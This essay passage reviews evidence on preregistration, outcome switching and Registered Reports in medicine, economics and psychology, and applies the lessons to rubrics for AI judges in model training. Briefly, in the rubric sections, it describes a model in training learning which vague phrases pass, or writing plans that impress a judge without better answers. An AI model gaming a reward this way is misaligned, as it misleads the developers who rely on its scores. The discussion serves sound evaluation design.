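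Registration doesn't prevent any of this, but it lets a suspicious reader find out. The reader still has to check carefully, because researchers can edit a ClinicalTrials.gov entry at any time and the main page shows the latest version. If the migraine researchers rewrote their entry to match the paper, a reader would have to open the history of changes to find the original outcome.

### Checking papers against their registrations

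*Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from leading journals, indexed in 2008. The editors' rule was three years old by then, but researchers had adequately registered only 147 of the trials, meaning before the trial ended and with a clear primary outcome. They had not registered 89 of the trials at all.

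Of the 147, 46 (31%) had a published primary outcome that differed from the registered one. The auditors could determine the effect of the change in 23 cases, and 19 of those favored a statistically significant result. Innocent mistakes should favor significance only about half the time, so 19 or more out of 23 would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time. The auditors couldn't tell which result the other 23 discrepancies favored, so those may have been more innocent.

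Later audits have found similar rates. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found changes to the primary outcome in 130 of 389 prospectively registered trials (33%). In gastroenterology, one of the three fields in the 2009 audit, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 (27%). *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found that 222 of 466 papers differed wholly or partly from the registered primary outcomes, and only four gave specific reasons.

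Some registrations are too vague to check against the published outcome. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 26% of 413 registered trials published a different primary outcome from the one first registered, and another 13% had registered an outcome too poorly specified to compare.

Two small audits from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* compared 45 papers with the final version of their registry entries. Primary outcomes differed in 8 (18%) and secondary outcomes in 30 (67%). The figure for primary outcomes is lower than the older ones, but comparing papers with the final entry misses any outcome that researchers had already changed in the registry. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating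 exercise therapy* covers 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Researchers had registered only 13 in advance, and only 4 of those reported a single primary outcome that matched a single, unaltered registered one.

### What happened when someone complained

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Audits usually appear years after the papers they criticize, but this team checked the trials as they came out and asked the journals to correct the record. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that require a paper to report every planned outcome and declare any change made after the trial began.

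For each trial, the team looked for a full protocol from before the trial started and used the registry entry if there was none. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the change was disclosed in the paper. The papers on the 67 trials left out 19 of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 367 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes that were not identified as new.

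Fifty-eight trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy, but the average trial had almost 14 planned outcomes, and failing to report one of them was enough to count. Only 13 trials (19%) left out a primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues didn't assess whether the discrepancies made treatments look better, so their count doesn't show how often broken rules led to biased conclusions.

The team sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them.

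| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

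The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that readers could compare the documents themselves. Goldacre and colleagues had found that this comparison took between one and seven hours per trial. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but papers across the five journals added almost as many new outcomes as they dropped. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters, after an average delay of 150 days, and its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes had been misreported. The *BMJ* posted its letters online and formally corrected one trial.

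The editors of *Annals* published a long critique of the project, writing that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They were right that a planned outcome can turn out to be a bad one and that registry entries can be out of date, but CONSORT allows changes as long as the paper declares them. The editors also preferred protocols to registries as a record of the plan, although none of their five trials had a public protocol dated before the trial started. In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change the editors said they had already planned.

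The audit held up well. Goldacre and colleagues posted every coding sheet online. The researchers they had criticized had good reason to look for mistakes, but the team learned of only two errors among 756 discrepancies. They also followed their own rule by declaring two outcomes they had added to their original plan.

In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyzed the trial researchers' answers. Twenty teams replied to the published letters. Eight acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and one of these explained that it had left out an outcome, assisted vaginal delivery, by mistake. Another blamed the word limit for its incomplete account of two primary outcomes, although its paper had added 16 unplanned outcomes. Three teams said they should have updated the registry afterwards, which would have hidden the discrepancy by making the registered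 plan match the paper.

The PATHWAY-2 team, which ran a trial of blood pressure drugs, had a better defense. They said they had signed and dated their analysis plan before anyone saw which patients had received which drug. If so, the results can't have influenced their choice of outcomes. In the earlier notation, $\phi$ changed during the trial but never became $\phi(y)$. Goldacre and colleagues objected that CONSORT requires a paper to declare any change made after a trial starts, and that this trial had several conflicting sets of "prespecified" outcomes in different places. Both sides may be right. The change may have been harmless, but readers had no simple way to tell it from a harmful one.

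Medicine had public plans, endorsed guidelines and a rule backed by the leading journals, but researchers still often broke their commitments because hardly anyone compared the papers with the plans. Editors left that job to readers, authors or the registries. The law was also rarely enforced. Researchers who fail to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov can face fines of more than $10,000 a day, but Decker and Ottaviani found that by April 2023 the US regulator had issued four notices and collected no fines.

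The institute's heart trials may have been different because the funder was monitoring them. Of the 25 later trials, 22 reported no significant effect on their primary outcome, even though 12 of the 25 had a significant benefit on another outcome that their researchers could have promoted. Developers who publish a rubric for an AI judge are in a similar position to the medical journals, since the rubric constrains the judge only if someone checks the scores against it. But developers already have the rubric, the answers and the scores, and software can do part of the kind of comparison that took Goldacre's team up to seven hours per trial.

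## Economics experiments registered with and without a detailed plan

The medical audits mostly checked whether papers reported the outcomes their researchers had registered. Researchers can pass that check and still be free to choose how they analyze those outcomes. Economics experiments can show how much this freedom matters, because economists can register a trial with or without an analysis plan.

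The American Economic Association runs a registry for randomized trials in the social sciences. Its required fields include the trial's dates, primary outcomes, design and sample size. Researchers can also attach a pre-analysis plan, but nobody vets it the way reviewers vet the plan in a Registered Report. The published paper can use the same sentence to say that the study is registered whether or not it had a plan. In psychology, preregistration normally includes the plan.

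### Bunching at the significance threshold

In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from the randomized trials that 15 leading economics journals published from 2018 to 2021. They counted 83 of the 314 articles as preregistered because the researchers had registered the trial before it ended. Of these, 44 had a pre-analysis plan and 39 did not.

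Brodeur and colleagues' main test resembles the one Decker and Ottaviani used on drug trials, which checked for an excess of z-scores just above the significance threshold of 1.96. Such an excess can come from p-hacking, or from journals that reject results that fall just short of the threshold. Brodeur and colleagues found such an excess in their data.

To compare groups of articles, they used a caliper test, which takes only the results in a narrow window, here z-scores from 1.46 to 2.46, and measures the share above 1.96. A group with more p-hacking or more publication bias should have a higher share. The test can't separate those two causes and, like Decker and Ottaviani's, can't detect either one in results well past the threshold.

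They also estimated publication bias with a method by the economists Andrews and Kasy, which compares a significant result's chance of being published with a nonsignificant result's. A ratio of 1 would mean no bias.

| Articles | Share of results just above the threshold, compared with unregistered articles | Relative chance of publication for a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | – | 1.67 |
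| All preregistered | 2.0 points lower | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without a plan | 1.5 points higher | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a plan | 4.8 points lower | 1.38 |

Registration by itself made no detectable difference. The gap of 2.0 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), and it stayed between 2 and 3 points after adjusting for author, journal and year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points lower to 3 points higher, so a modest benefit remains possible. Only 29 of the 83 articles came from trials registered before they started, but their results also bunched above the threshold.

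Plans did seem to matter. Among preregistered articles, the share of results just above the threshold was about 10 percentage points lower in those with a plan. The five versions of this estimate ranged from 7 to 15 points, and four were statistically significant. The difference appeared only at the 5% significance threshold, not at the 10% threshold that economists also use.

A plan also has less to correct in randomized trials than in other economic research. In earlier work, some of the same economists put the publication ratio at 4.72 for studies that use instrumental variables, another common way to estimate causal effects.

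### Careful plans or careful authors

In the table, articles with a plan had less bunching than registered articles without one, but not detectably less than unregistered articles (the gap was 4.8 points, with a standard error of 3.7). Part of the apparent benefit of a plan therefore comes from the comparison group, since registered articles without a plan looked slightly worse than unregistered ones.

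Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that selection could explain this. Some researchers may register with as little detail as possible because they want the credibility of registration without the restrictions. If so, researchers inclined to p-hack are overrepresented among those who register without a plan, and those who register with one would have avoided p-hacking anyway. Journals would then gain little by requiring plans, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the correlation might not hold under such a rule.

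Adjusting for authors' experience, gender, universities and editorial positions, as well as the journal and year, raised the estimated benefit of a plan from 7 points to 12. This is mildly reassuring, because the estimate should have shrunk if those traits explained the benefit. But none of them measures how careful a researcher is. The clearest predictor of whether authors attached a plan was a doctorate from a top university, and surprisingly, authors who had one were less likely to attach a plan.

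The comparison was also exploratory. Brodeur and colleagues had written a plan for their own study, but they added the analysis of pre-analysis plans later, after other researchers suggested it.

The evidence that specificity makes a plan work is indirect, because Brodeur and colleagues counted any attached write-up as a plan, however thin. They tested specificity separately by sorting registrations into vague ones, with outcomes such as "health outcomes", and specific ones, with outcomes such as "incidence of cardiac arrest". Specific wording had no clear relation to bunching (p = 0.27). The publication ratios for registered outcomes were also similar, at 1.71 with specific wording and 1.77 with vague wording.

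Two things may explain this. First, about a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention, so its wording could not have constrained them. Second, defining an outcome precisely settles only one of the choices in an analysis, while a full plan can also settle the statistical model, the control variables and the rules for excluding data.

### What the plans contained

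To check how many of these choices researchers had settled, Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, read 195 plans that economists and political scientists had registered between 2011 and 2016. They judged the definitions of the main variables by a test from Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*. A definition is precise enough if two programmers, each given the plan, could prepare the variable without asking questions and would get the same result.

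| Element | Share specified |
|---|---|
| Treatment or main explanatory variable | 93% |
| Hypothesis, including the direction of the effect | 90% |
| Primary outcome | 77% |
| Statistical model | 68% |
| Method for standard errors | 37% |
| Missing data or dropouts | 25% |
| Chance imbalances between groups | 20% |
| Participants who don't follow their assigned treatment | 13% |
| Outliers | 8% |

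Just over half of the plans met the first four requirements. Researchers were good at stating what they expected to find, but much worse at planning for what they would do if something went wrong. In 44% of the plans, it was unclear how many control variables the researchers intended to use.

A precise plan can also leave researchers plenty of choice if it lists many hypotheses. Twenty-nine percent of the plans listed more than 20. Of the plans with more than five, only 29% committed to correcting for testing many hypotheses at once.

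Ofosu and Posner then compared 93 of the plans with the resulting papers. In 61% of cases, the paper or its appendix reported every primary hypothesis. The median paper left out a quarter of its planned hypotheses, primary and secondary. Eighteen percent of the papers tested new hypotheses, and most of those didn't identify them as new. The statistical model differed from the plan in 19% of cases, and only one of those 14 papers disclosed the change.

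But when a plan included rules for missing data, outliers or participants who didn't follow their treatment, the researchers always followed those rules. This may be because an exact rule is harder to break without noticing, or because the researchers who write such rules are also the ones who keep them, which would be the selection problem again.

### A vague outcome and a vague criterion

Olken used an after-school tutoring program to show how many choices a simple outcome involves. Suppose researchers register "academic achievement, measured by test scores". The tutored pupils' average score rises from 60 to 68 in math and from 62 to 64 in reading. The other pupils' average rises from 63 to 67 in math and from 61 to 65 in reading. The researchers can compare the groups in six ways, each of which fits the registration:

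| Tutored pupils minus other pupils | Math | Reading | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Improvement over the year | +4 | −2 | +1 |

A supporter of the program could report four extra points of improvement in math, and an opponent could report that tutoring held pupils back in reading. If the researchers can also choose among points, percentiles and pass rates, and can keep or drop extreme scores, they have 36 possible analyses, though these overlap heavily.

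Now suppose they register "the average of each pupil's math and reading scores in June, minus the same average in September, in points, for every pupil who took all four tests". That leaves one analysis, and its result is +1.

A rubric criterion can be vague in the same way. Suppose someone asks about taking ibuprofen for back pain, and the rubric gives 5 points to an answer that "provides adequate safety information". One answer tells readers to check with a doctor if they have any health conditions. Another warns that ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding for people on blood thinners, but doesn't give a maximum dose.

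A judge that prefers the first answer can decide that its advice covers every condition and that safety information is inadequate without a maximum dose. A judge that prefers the second can decide that only a named danger counts. Both judges have followed the rubric, and a model in training may learn which vague phrases tend to pass.

If the criterion is instead "warns that ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding for people taking blood thinners", the first answer fails and the second passes. The maximum dose would need its own criterion. Developers can adapt Olken's test by giving two judges the same criterion and the same answer, and rewriting the criterion if the judges disagree.

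### A model of selective reporting

Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, model mathematically what a plan achieves. In their model, an analyst reports results to a decision maker, as a drug company does to a regulator or a researcher does to a journal editor. The analyst always wants a favorable decision, while the decision maker wants a correct one. The analyst can hide results but can't falsify them.

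The decision maker also doesn't know which results exist. If one is missing, the analyst may have hidden it, or the experiment may have fallen through. The model has four steps:

1. The decision maker commits to a rule for turning reports into decisions.
2. The analyst, who has some private information, sends a message $M$. This is the plan.
3. The analyst sees the available results $X_J$, where $J$ is the set of experiments that worked, and reports those in a subset $I$ of $J$.
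4. The decision maker applies the rule to $M$, $I$ and the reported results $X_I$.

Suppose two experimental sites each estimate the same effect with a standard error of 1. The decision maker wants to test whether the treatment has any benefit, with at most a 5% chance of approving a useless one. A single estimate must then exceed 1.645. If there are two estimates, their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$ must exceed 1.645.

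If the estimates are 2.0 and −0.5, the combined figure is 1.06 and the treatment fails, but it passes if the analyst reports only the first site. If the decision maker takes reports at face value and both results are available, a treatment with no effect passes about 11% of the time. With ten sites, Kasy and Spiess put the figure close to 50%.

The decision maker could refuse to approve anything without both results, but would then reject a good treatment whenever one site produced no result. Looking only at the first site would also stop the cherry-picking, but it would ignore the second. A plan avoids both problems because the analyst says beforehand which sites will produce results and the decision maker uses exactly those, so an analyst who named both sites can't win approval by leaving one out.

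The main result concerns which decision rules can work at all. A rule must never punish the analyst for reporting more, and it must make honesty the analyst's best choice when writing the plan. For hypothesis tests, Kasy and Spiess prove that the best rule of this kind has a simple form. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses any test $t(X)$ of the full data that keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%. The decision maker then approves with probability

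$$b(X_I, I) = \inf_{X' :\, X'_I = X_I} t(X').$$

The decision maker treats every unreported result as if it had the worst value for the analyst, so the analyst never gains by hiding one. Without a plan, no workable rule can use what the analyst privately knows. The decision maker and the analyst don't need a plan if they want the same thing.

The proof assumes that the two sides start with the same beliefs, and that the results depend only on the truth about the treatment, not on the analyst's private information or on which experiments worked. It also assumes that plans take no effort to write or read, that reviewers can't ask for more results, and that the analyst has no reputation to protect. The theorem on tests covers only a single hypothesis.

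The worst-case rule applies directly to rubrics. A judge biased toward an answer might skip a criterion the answer fails, so developers should count skipped criteria as unmet. Explicit aggregation already does this because it divides by the rubric's total weight.

Other parts of Kasy and Spiess's model fit AI training less well. A drug's effect is the same whichever test the analyst specifies, while a trained model's answers change in response to the rubric. In their model, the reason for a plan is a conflict of interest, but an AI judge's standards can shift to fit the answer it is grading even if it has no interest in the outcome. Kasy and Spiess mention that inconsistency over time might be a separate reason to commit, but they don't analyze it.

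### The cost of detail

Critics of detailed plans would first dispute the assumption that plans take no effort to write. Olken pointed out that economics papers seldom test a single hypothesis. The question behind a paper's fourth table often depends on the answer in the third, so a complete plan has to cover results that never occur. If each test can come out positive, negative or null, and each result calls for a different next test, researchers have to plan 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 tests to run a sequence of four.

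Researchers can't foresee every good reason to leave data out of an analysis. Olken gives the example of a study of scholarships in Kenya. Lightning struck a school, some local people connected the strike with the organization running the program, and several schools then withdrew. This gave the researchers a good reason to leave those schools out of some analyses.

Each extra hypothesis also makes the others harder to confirm. The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni adjustment, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A test that would have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect if it were the only one in the plan has a 71% chance with two hypotheses, 59% with five and 50% with ten. A World Bank blog post describes the work of the economists Anderson and Magruder, who therefore advise leaving out hypotheses that matter little or are unlikely to yield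 a finding.

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020) argued, in *In Praise of Moderation*, that filling in the fields of the economics registry is often enough, and that a plan should be a short, nonbinding record of initial intentions. In the weeks before a trial starts, a researcher may have to choose between writing out the analysis and testing the survey questions, and only the analysis can be done later. They also worried that if readers discount everything outside the plan, researchers will stop looking for surprises or will avoid complicated experiments.

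Olken was one of the authors. Several of the group had written very detailed plans themselves and now regretted the example they had set. Another post on a World Bank blog noted that the group included editors of four leading economics journals, so researchers were bound to listen.

The results on registration without a plan cast some doubt on this advice. The 39 articles without a plan had only the registry fields, and they showed no sign of less p-hacking or publication bias than unregistered articles. Selection may account for some of this, but nothing in the data suggests that the fields alone are enough.

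Researchers who use plans also seem to find the effort bearable. In a survey by Ofosu and Posner, 26% said a typical plan took more than a month to write, but 64% agreed that plans were worth the considerable time. About eight in ten had improved their study because they wrote a plan, and only 11% felt that plans greatly restricted how they explored their data. These answers probably overstate how favorably researchers in general view plans, because only 155 of the 664 who received the survey replied, and 81% of those had already registered a plan.

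Both sides accept that researchers should be free to go beyond the plan. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) models a researcher who reports the planned estimate and then adds a second one, using whatever method now looks better. Banerjee and colleagues suggest putting the results of the plan in a short separate report, so that the paper itself can depart from the plan.

A simple plan may also lose less statistical power than one would expect. Kasy and Spiess worked through an example based on an experiment about what motivates people to work harder. When the analyst knew which two treatments would produce results, the best possible plan had a 52% chance of detecting an effect, and a standard test that can be described in one sentence had a 50% chance. When the analyst wasn't sure, the chances were 32% and 26%. The more detailed plan therefore helped more when the analyst was uncertain, which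 is also when a detailed plan is hardest to write.

The labor of writing a detailed plan, which economists complain about, hardly matters for AI developers because language models already write their rubrics. But a detailed rubric can still miss something important. If it covers only blood thinners, an answer earns no credit for identifying a more serious danger in the patient's question. Banerjee and colleagues favor more detail when researchers could measure an outcome in several ways or when someone involved has a stake in the result. In training, that would mean spelling out the criteria that judges interpret differently, and perhaps reserving some credit for good points that nobody listed, even though that credit will be the easiest part of the score to manipulate.

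## Registered Reports in psychology

An economist who follows a detailed plan exactly must still submit the finished paper to journals that may prefer significant results. A Registered Report avoids this problem because the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) traces the idea to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who suggested in 1966 that journals judge studies by their procedures alone. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) describes an early version that a parapsychology journal tried from the mid-1970s. Psychology journals adopted the modern format in 2013, and more than 300 journals in many fields now offer it.

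### Two stages of review

In the first stage, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect the data. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better control condition while there is still time to change the study. If the plan passes, the journal accepts the paper in principle, which means it promises to publish it whether or not the results support the hypotheses, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results fairly.

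The researchers then run the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers check whether the researchers kept to the plan and whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but they may not reopen debate about the hypotheses or methods. If a reviewer notices a flaw missed in the first stage, the researchers usually only have to discuss it in the paper. Binney and colleagues add that researchers can make only minor changes to an accepted plan, and only with the editor's approval.

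A journal can still reject careless work. The first-stage plan can include quality checks, such as whether participants received the treatment, as long as these checks don't depend on the main result. Such rejections seem to be very rare. Chambers was the editor for Registered Reports at three journals, and none of them had rejected a paper at the second stage. The main drawback is that the first review usually delays the start of the research by several months.

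Registered Reports change researchers' incentives. Suppose that publication is worth $V$ to a researcher, and that a journal publishes a positive result with probability $p_+$ and a negative one with probability $p_-$. Turning a negative result into a positive one then gains the researcher $V(p_+ - p_-)$ on average. Ordinary preregistration makes it harder to turn a negative result into a positive one but doesn't change the gain from doing so. Acceptance in principle reduces that gain to zero by making the two probabilities equal.

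O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found that articles with more positive findings tended to receive more citations, in both Registered Reports and standard articles. Researchers with an accepted plan may therefore still hope for a positive result, even though they no longer need one to publish.

Registered Reports combine several changes that other formats make separately. In results-blind review, for example, researchers finish the study first, and reviewers then judge the paper without seeing the results.

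| Format | Researchers fix the plan before the data | Reviewers can improve the study | Acceptance is independent of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard article | No | No | No |
| Ordinary preregistration | Yes | No | No |
| Results-blind review | No | No | Yes |
| Registered Report | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Results-blind review doesn't stop researchers from p-hacking before they submit. They can also send their impressive results to an ordinary journal and use results-blind review only for the rest.

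### How often the results support the hypothesis

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology, published by November 2018, with a random sample of 152 standard articles that contained some form of the phrase "test the hypothesis". They coded whether each article reported support for its first hypothesis, counting partial support as positive. The share reporting support was 96% among the standard articles and 44% among the Registered Reports.

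Some of this gap could come from differences in what the researchers were testing. Researchers who know that a journal will publish their results may choose riskier hypotheses. But riskier hypotheses in Registered Reports can't explain why the rate in standard articles was as high as 96%. Suppose that a share $h$ of hypotheses is true, that studies detect a true effect with probability $P$ (their statistical power), and that 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive. The expected share of positive results is

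$$hP + 0.05(1-h).$$

Some journals require Registered Reports to have 90% power. At that level, a positive result rate of 44% means that about 46% of the hypotheses were true. Standard articles with the same power would reach only 90% even if every hypothesis were true, and many psychology studies have had much lower power. Counting partial support as positive raises the rate somewhat but seems unlikely to make up the difference, so some negative results probably went unpublished or became positive through flexible analysis.

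Publication bias would have to be extreme to produce the gap by itself. The standard articles had 24 positive results for every negative one, while the Registered Reports had about 0.8. If both kinds of research had the same underlying success rate, a positive result would need to be about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one. For unregistered economics trials, Brodeur and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.67, although they counted every estimate in a paper, not just the main one. A mixture of publication bias, flexible analysis and safer hypotheses therefore seems more likely, and some researchers may also have rewritten their hypotheses to fit their results.

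Psychologists also often use Registered Reports for replications, sometimes because they doubt the original finding, so Scheel and colleagues looked at original research separately. Without replications, the rate of support in Registered Reports rose to only about 50%, according to O'Mahony, while the rate in standard articles stayed at about 95%. Replications therefore explain only a small part of the gap. The hypotheses in Registered Reports of original research may still have been riskier than those in standard articles, and Chambers and Tzavella suggest comparing how plausible the hypotheses in each format were.

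O'Mahony matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two standard articles from the same journal and period. This was a closer comparison than in the 2021 study, where only three journals had supplied both kinds of article, so differences between journals could have contributed to the gap. O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis in an article. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later made a similar comparison in sport and exercise science in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*.

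| Comparison | Hypotheses counted | Supported in Registered Reports | Supported in standard articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | First only | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony | All | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues | First only | 70% | 86% |
| Tsai and colleagues | All | 54% | 79% |

The gap in O'Mahony's data was smaller but still large, at 32 percentage points instead of 52, mainly because the rate for standard articles was lower. Scheel and colleagues had suspected that researchers writing standard articles tend to put their successful hypotheses first. But in Tsai and colleagues' data, first hypotheses were successful more often in both formats, so this may not be the whole explanation.

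Tsai and colleagues analyzed only ten Registered Reports. The difference was not significant for first hypotheses (p = 0.095), but it was significant across all hypotheses (p < 0.001). However, the 41 hypotheses in the Registered Reports came from those ten papers, and hypotheses in the same paper often succeed or fail together.

The coders in the two larger comparisons knew which format they were reading, which could have influenced their decisions. O'Mahony also found that reviewing the plan didn't make hypotheses easier to identify. On average, 69% of the hypotheses in a Registered Report were clearly identifiable, compared with 68% in a standard article. Scheel and colleagues had counted 64 different phrases introducing 97 hypotheses in Registered Reports.

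One possible reason is that authors can easily write a clear hypothesis after seeing the results. In a separate check of 12 articles of each kind, O'Mahony found some evidence of hypotheses written this way in standard articles and none in Registered Reports.

### How other researchers rated the papers

A lower rate of positive results doesn't show that Registered Reports are better research. In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports* (2021), Soderberg, Errington and colleagues had 353 researchers rate 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the Registered Reports, and the other half covered similar topics and appeared in the same journals around the same time.

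Each rater assessed one Registered Report and one matched paper, in random order. Raters first read the introduction and methods of the last study in each paper and rated it on eight criteria, including the rigor of the methods and the importance of the research regardless of its results. They then read the results and discussion and gave seven more ratings. Finally, they read the title and abstract and gave four ratings, including one for overall quality. Rating the methods first kept the results from influencing those ratings. Committing to a research method first had a similar effect in Ebersole's experiment.

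The Registered Reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, by an average of 0.46 points on a scale from −4 to +4. They did much better on rigor of methods and analysis, and on overall quality. The differences in novelty and creativity could be due to chance, which is some reassurance for critics who fear the format makes research dull. According to Chambers and Tzavella, the results held even among raters who were neutral or skeptical about Registered Reports.

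Including papers by the same lead authors makes it less likely that the results only reflect better researchers choosing the format. But a researcher may save the format for the best-planned projects, and the partly blinded raters may sometimes have recognized it. Some of the researchers, including Errington, worked at the Center for Open Science, which helps journals adopt Registered Reports. In the center's announcement of the study, *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), the researchers called the evidence preliminary and said a randomized trial would be a better test.

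If Registered Reports do improve quality, it may be because reviewers improve a study before it starts, or because they choose better studies when they have no exciting results to distract them.

### Preregistration without guaranteed publication

In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues found only one study that examined the effects of ordinary preregistration on positive results and effect sizes separately from those of Registered Reports. That study used 193 psychology studies that had earned either a journal's preregistration badge or a $1,000 prize for publishing a preregistered study. It matched each one with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature.

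| Measure | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size, as a correlation | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

A power analysis calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Preregistered studies seem to have been better planned, since the differences in power analyses and sample sizes were statistically significant. There was no statistically significant difference in how often they reported positive results or in their effect sizes.

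The larger samples make this harder to interpret, because they also detect more real effects. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study with 116 participants has about 58% power and one with 216 has about 84%. If half of all hypotheses were true, the share of positive results would rise from 31% to 45% without any p-hacking. The rate could therefore stay the same even if false positives fell. The researchers also found no difference after adjusting for sample size, but they described this as a crude test.

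They also counted results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, they looked up the result for each hypothesis in the plan, while for the others they counted every result except exploratory tests and checks of the method or its assumptions. The second count probably included minor results that the authors had never predicted, which would lower the rate for unregistered studies and make preregistration look less effective.

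Other comparisons are more favorable to preregistration, but their preregistered studies include Registered Reports. Pick and colleagues cite one in which 48% of results were positive in preregistered studies and 66% in others. In another, by Schäfer and Schwarz, the median effect size was 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. Schäfer and Schwarz also compared the two kinds of preregistration and found similar average effects, 0.18 in Registered Reports and 0.22 in ordinary preregistered studies. This suggests that a time-stamped plan may achieve much of the benefit by itself. However, their unregistered articles came from across psychology, so some of the difference between preregistered and unregistered studies could reflect their topics.

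The rates of positive results still suggest that outside review and guaranteed publication matter more than the time stamp. In O'Mahony's matched comparison, Registered Reports had a much lower rate of positive results than standard articles, while ordinary preregistration made no detectable difference. Preregistration could reduce p-hacking without changing this rate, because a journal that rejects negative results will publish mostly positive ones even if every author follows a plan exactly. Vague plans and undisclosed departures from them may also weaken ordinary preregistration, and reviewers of a Registered Report have a chance to catch both.

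A randomized trial could show whether the format itself causes the difference. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave the Center for Open Science $750,000 to run one with journals between September 2022 and August 2026, according to NSF's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format*. There seem to be no published results yet, nor any other randomized or quasi-experimental evidence from 2025 or 2026. The 2026 comparison in sport science was observational.

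Random assignment would deal with the problem that researchers choose their own format. But a trial with only Registered Reports and standard articles couldn't separate the effect of reviewing plans from that of guaranteeing publication. Separating them would require a third group that receives reviews of its plans but no promise of publication.

### Review and reward in AI training

Outside review should be fairly easy to adapt to AI training. People who are not training the model could review the rubric before training starts, when a bad criterion is still easy to fix. They could also prepare a set of answers that experts have rated as good or bad, like the quality checks in a Registered Report. If the AI judge's scores disagreed with the experts' ratings, the developers would have reason to distrust its other scores, however good they looked. After training, the reviewers could check whether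 the judge had followed the rubric.

A reward that is independent of the result has no direct counterpart for the trained model. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that answer. Reinforcement learning adjusts $\theta$ to increase the expected reward

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y).$$

If every answer earned the same reward $c$, the expected reward would be $c$ for any $\theta$, because the probabilities add up to 1, and the gradient would be zero. A psychologist with a guaranteed publication can still want to find out the truth, but a model can't learn through reinforcement learning without differences in reward.

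Registered Reports reduce the pressure on researchers but move some of it to the plan, which researchers can write to please reviewers. For example, comparing two groups with 90% power takes about 85 people per group if the expected difference is half a standard deviation, but about 235 if it is 0.3 standard deviations. A researcher with little money has a reason to assume the larger difference, so reviewers need to ask whether it is realistic. Developers who reward a model for its plan instead of its final answer would face a similar problem, because the model could learn to write plans that impress the judge without giving better answers.

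Developers can more easily apply the idea to themselves. A team that needs a higher score to get its model released has a reason to choose a lenient rubric or to report only the evaluation on which the model did best. Before training starts, the team could agree to have an outside group evaluate the model and publish the results whatever they are. This would be the closest counterpart to acceptance in principle, but it would change only the developers' incentives.

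## Departures from registered plans and how they are found

Reviewers of a Registered Report compare the finished paper with the accepted plan. In ordinary preregistration, nobody is assigned to make this comparison, so readers mostly rely on the authors' word that they kept to the plan. In 2023, a team that included leading advocates of preregistration wrote that they had preregistered every analysis in a paper, but they had not preregistered the main one.

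### A retracted paper on rigorous methods

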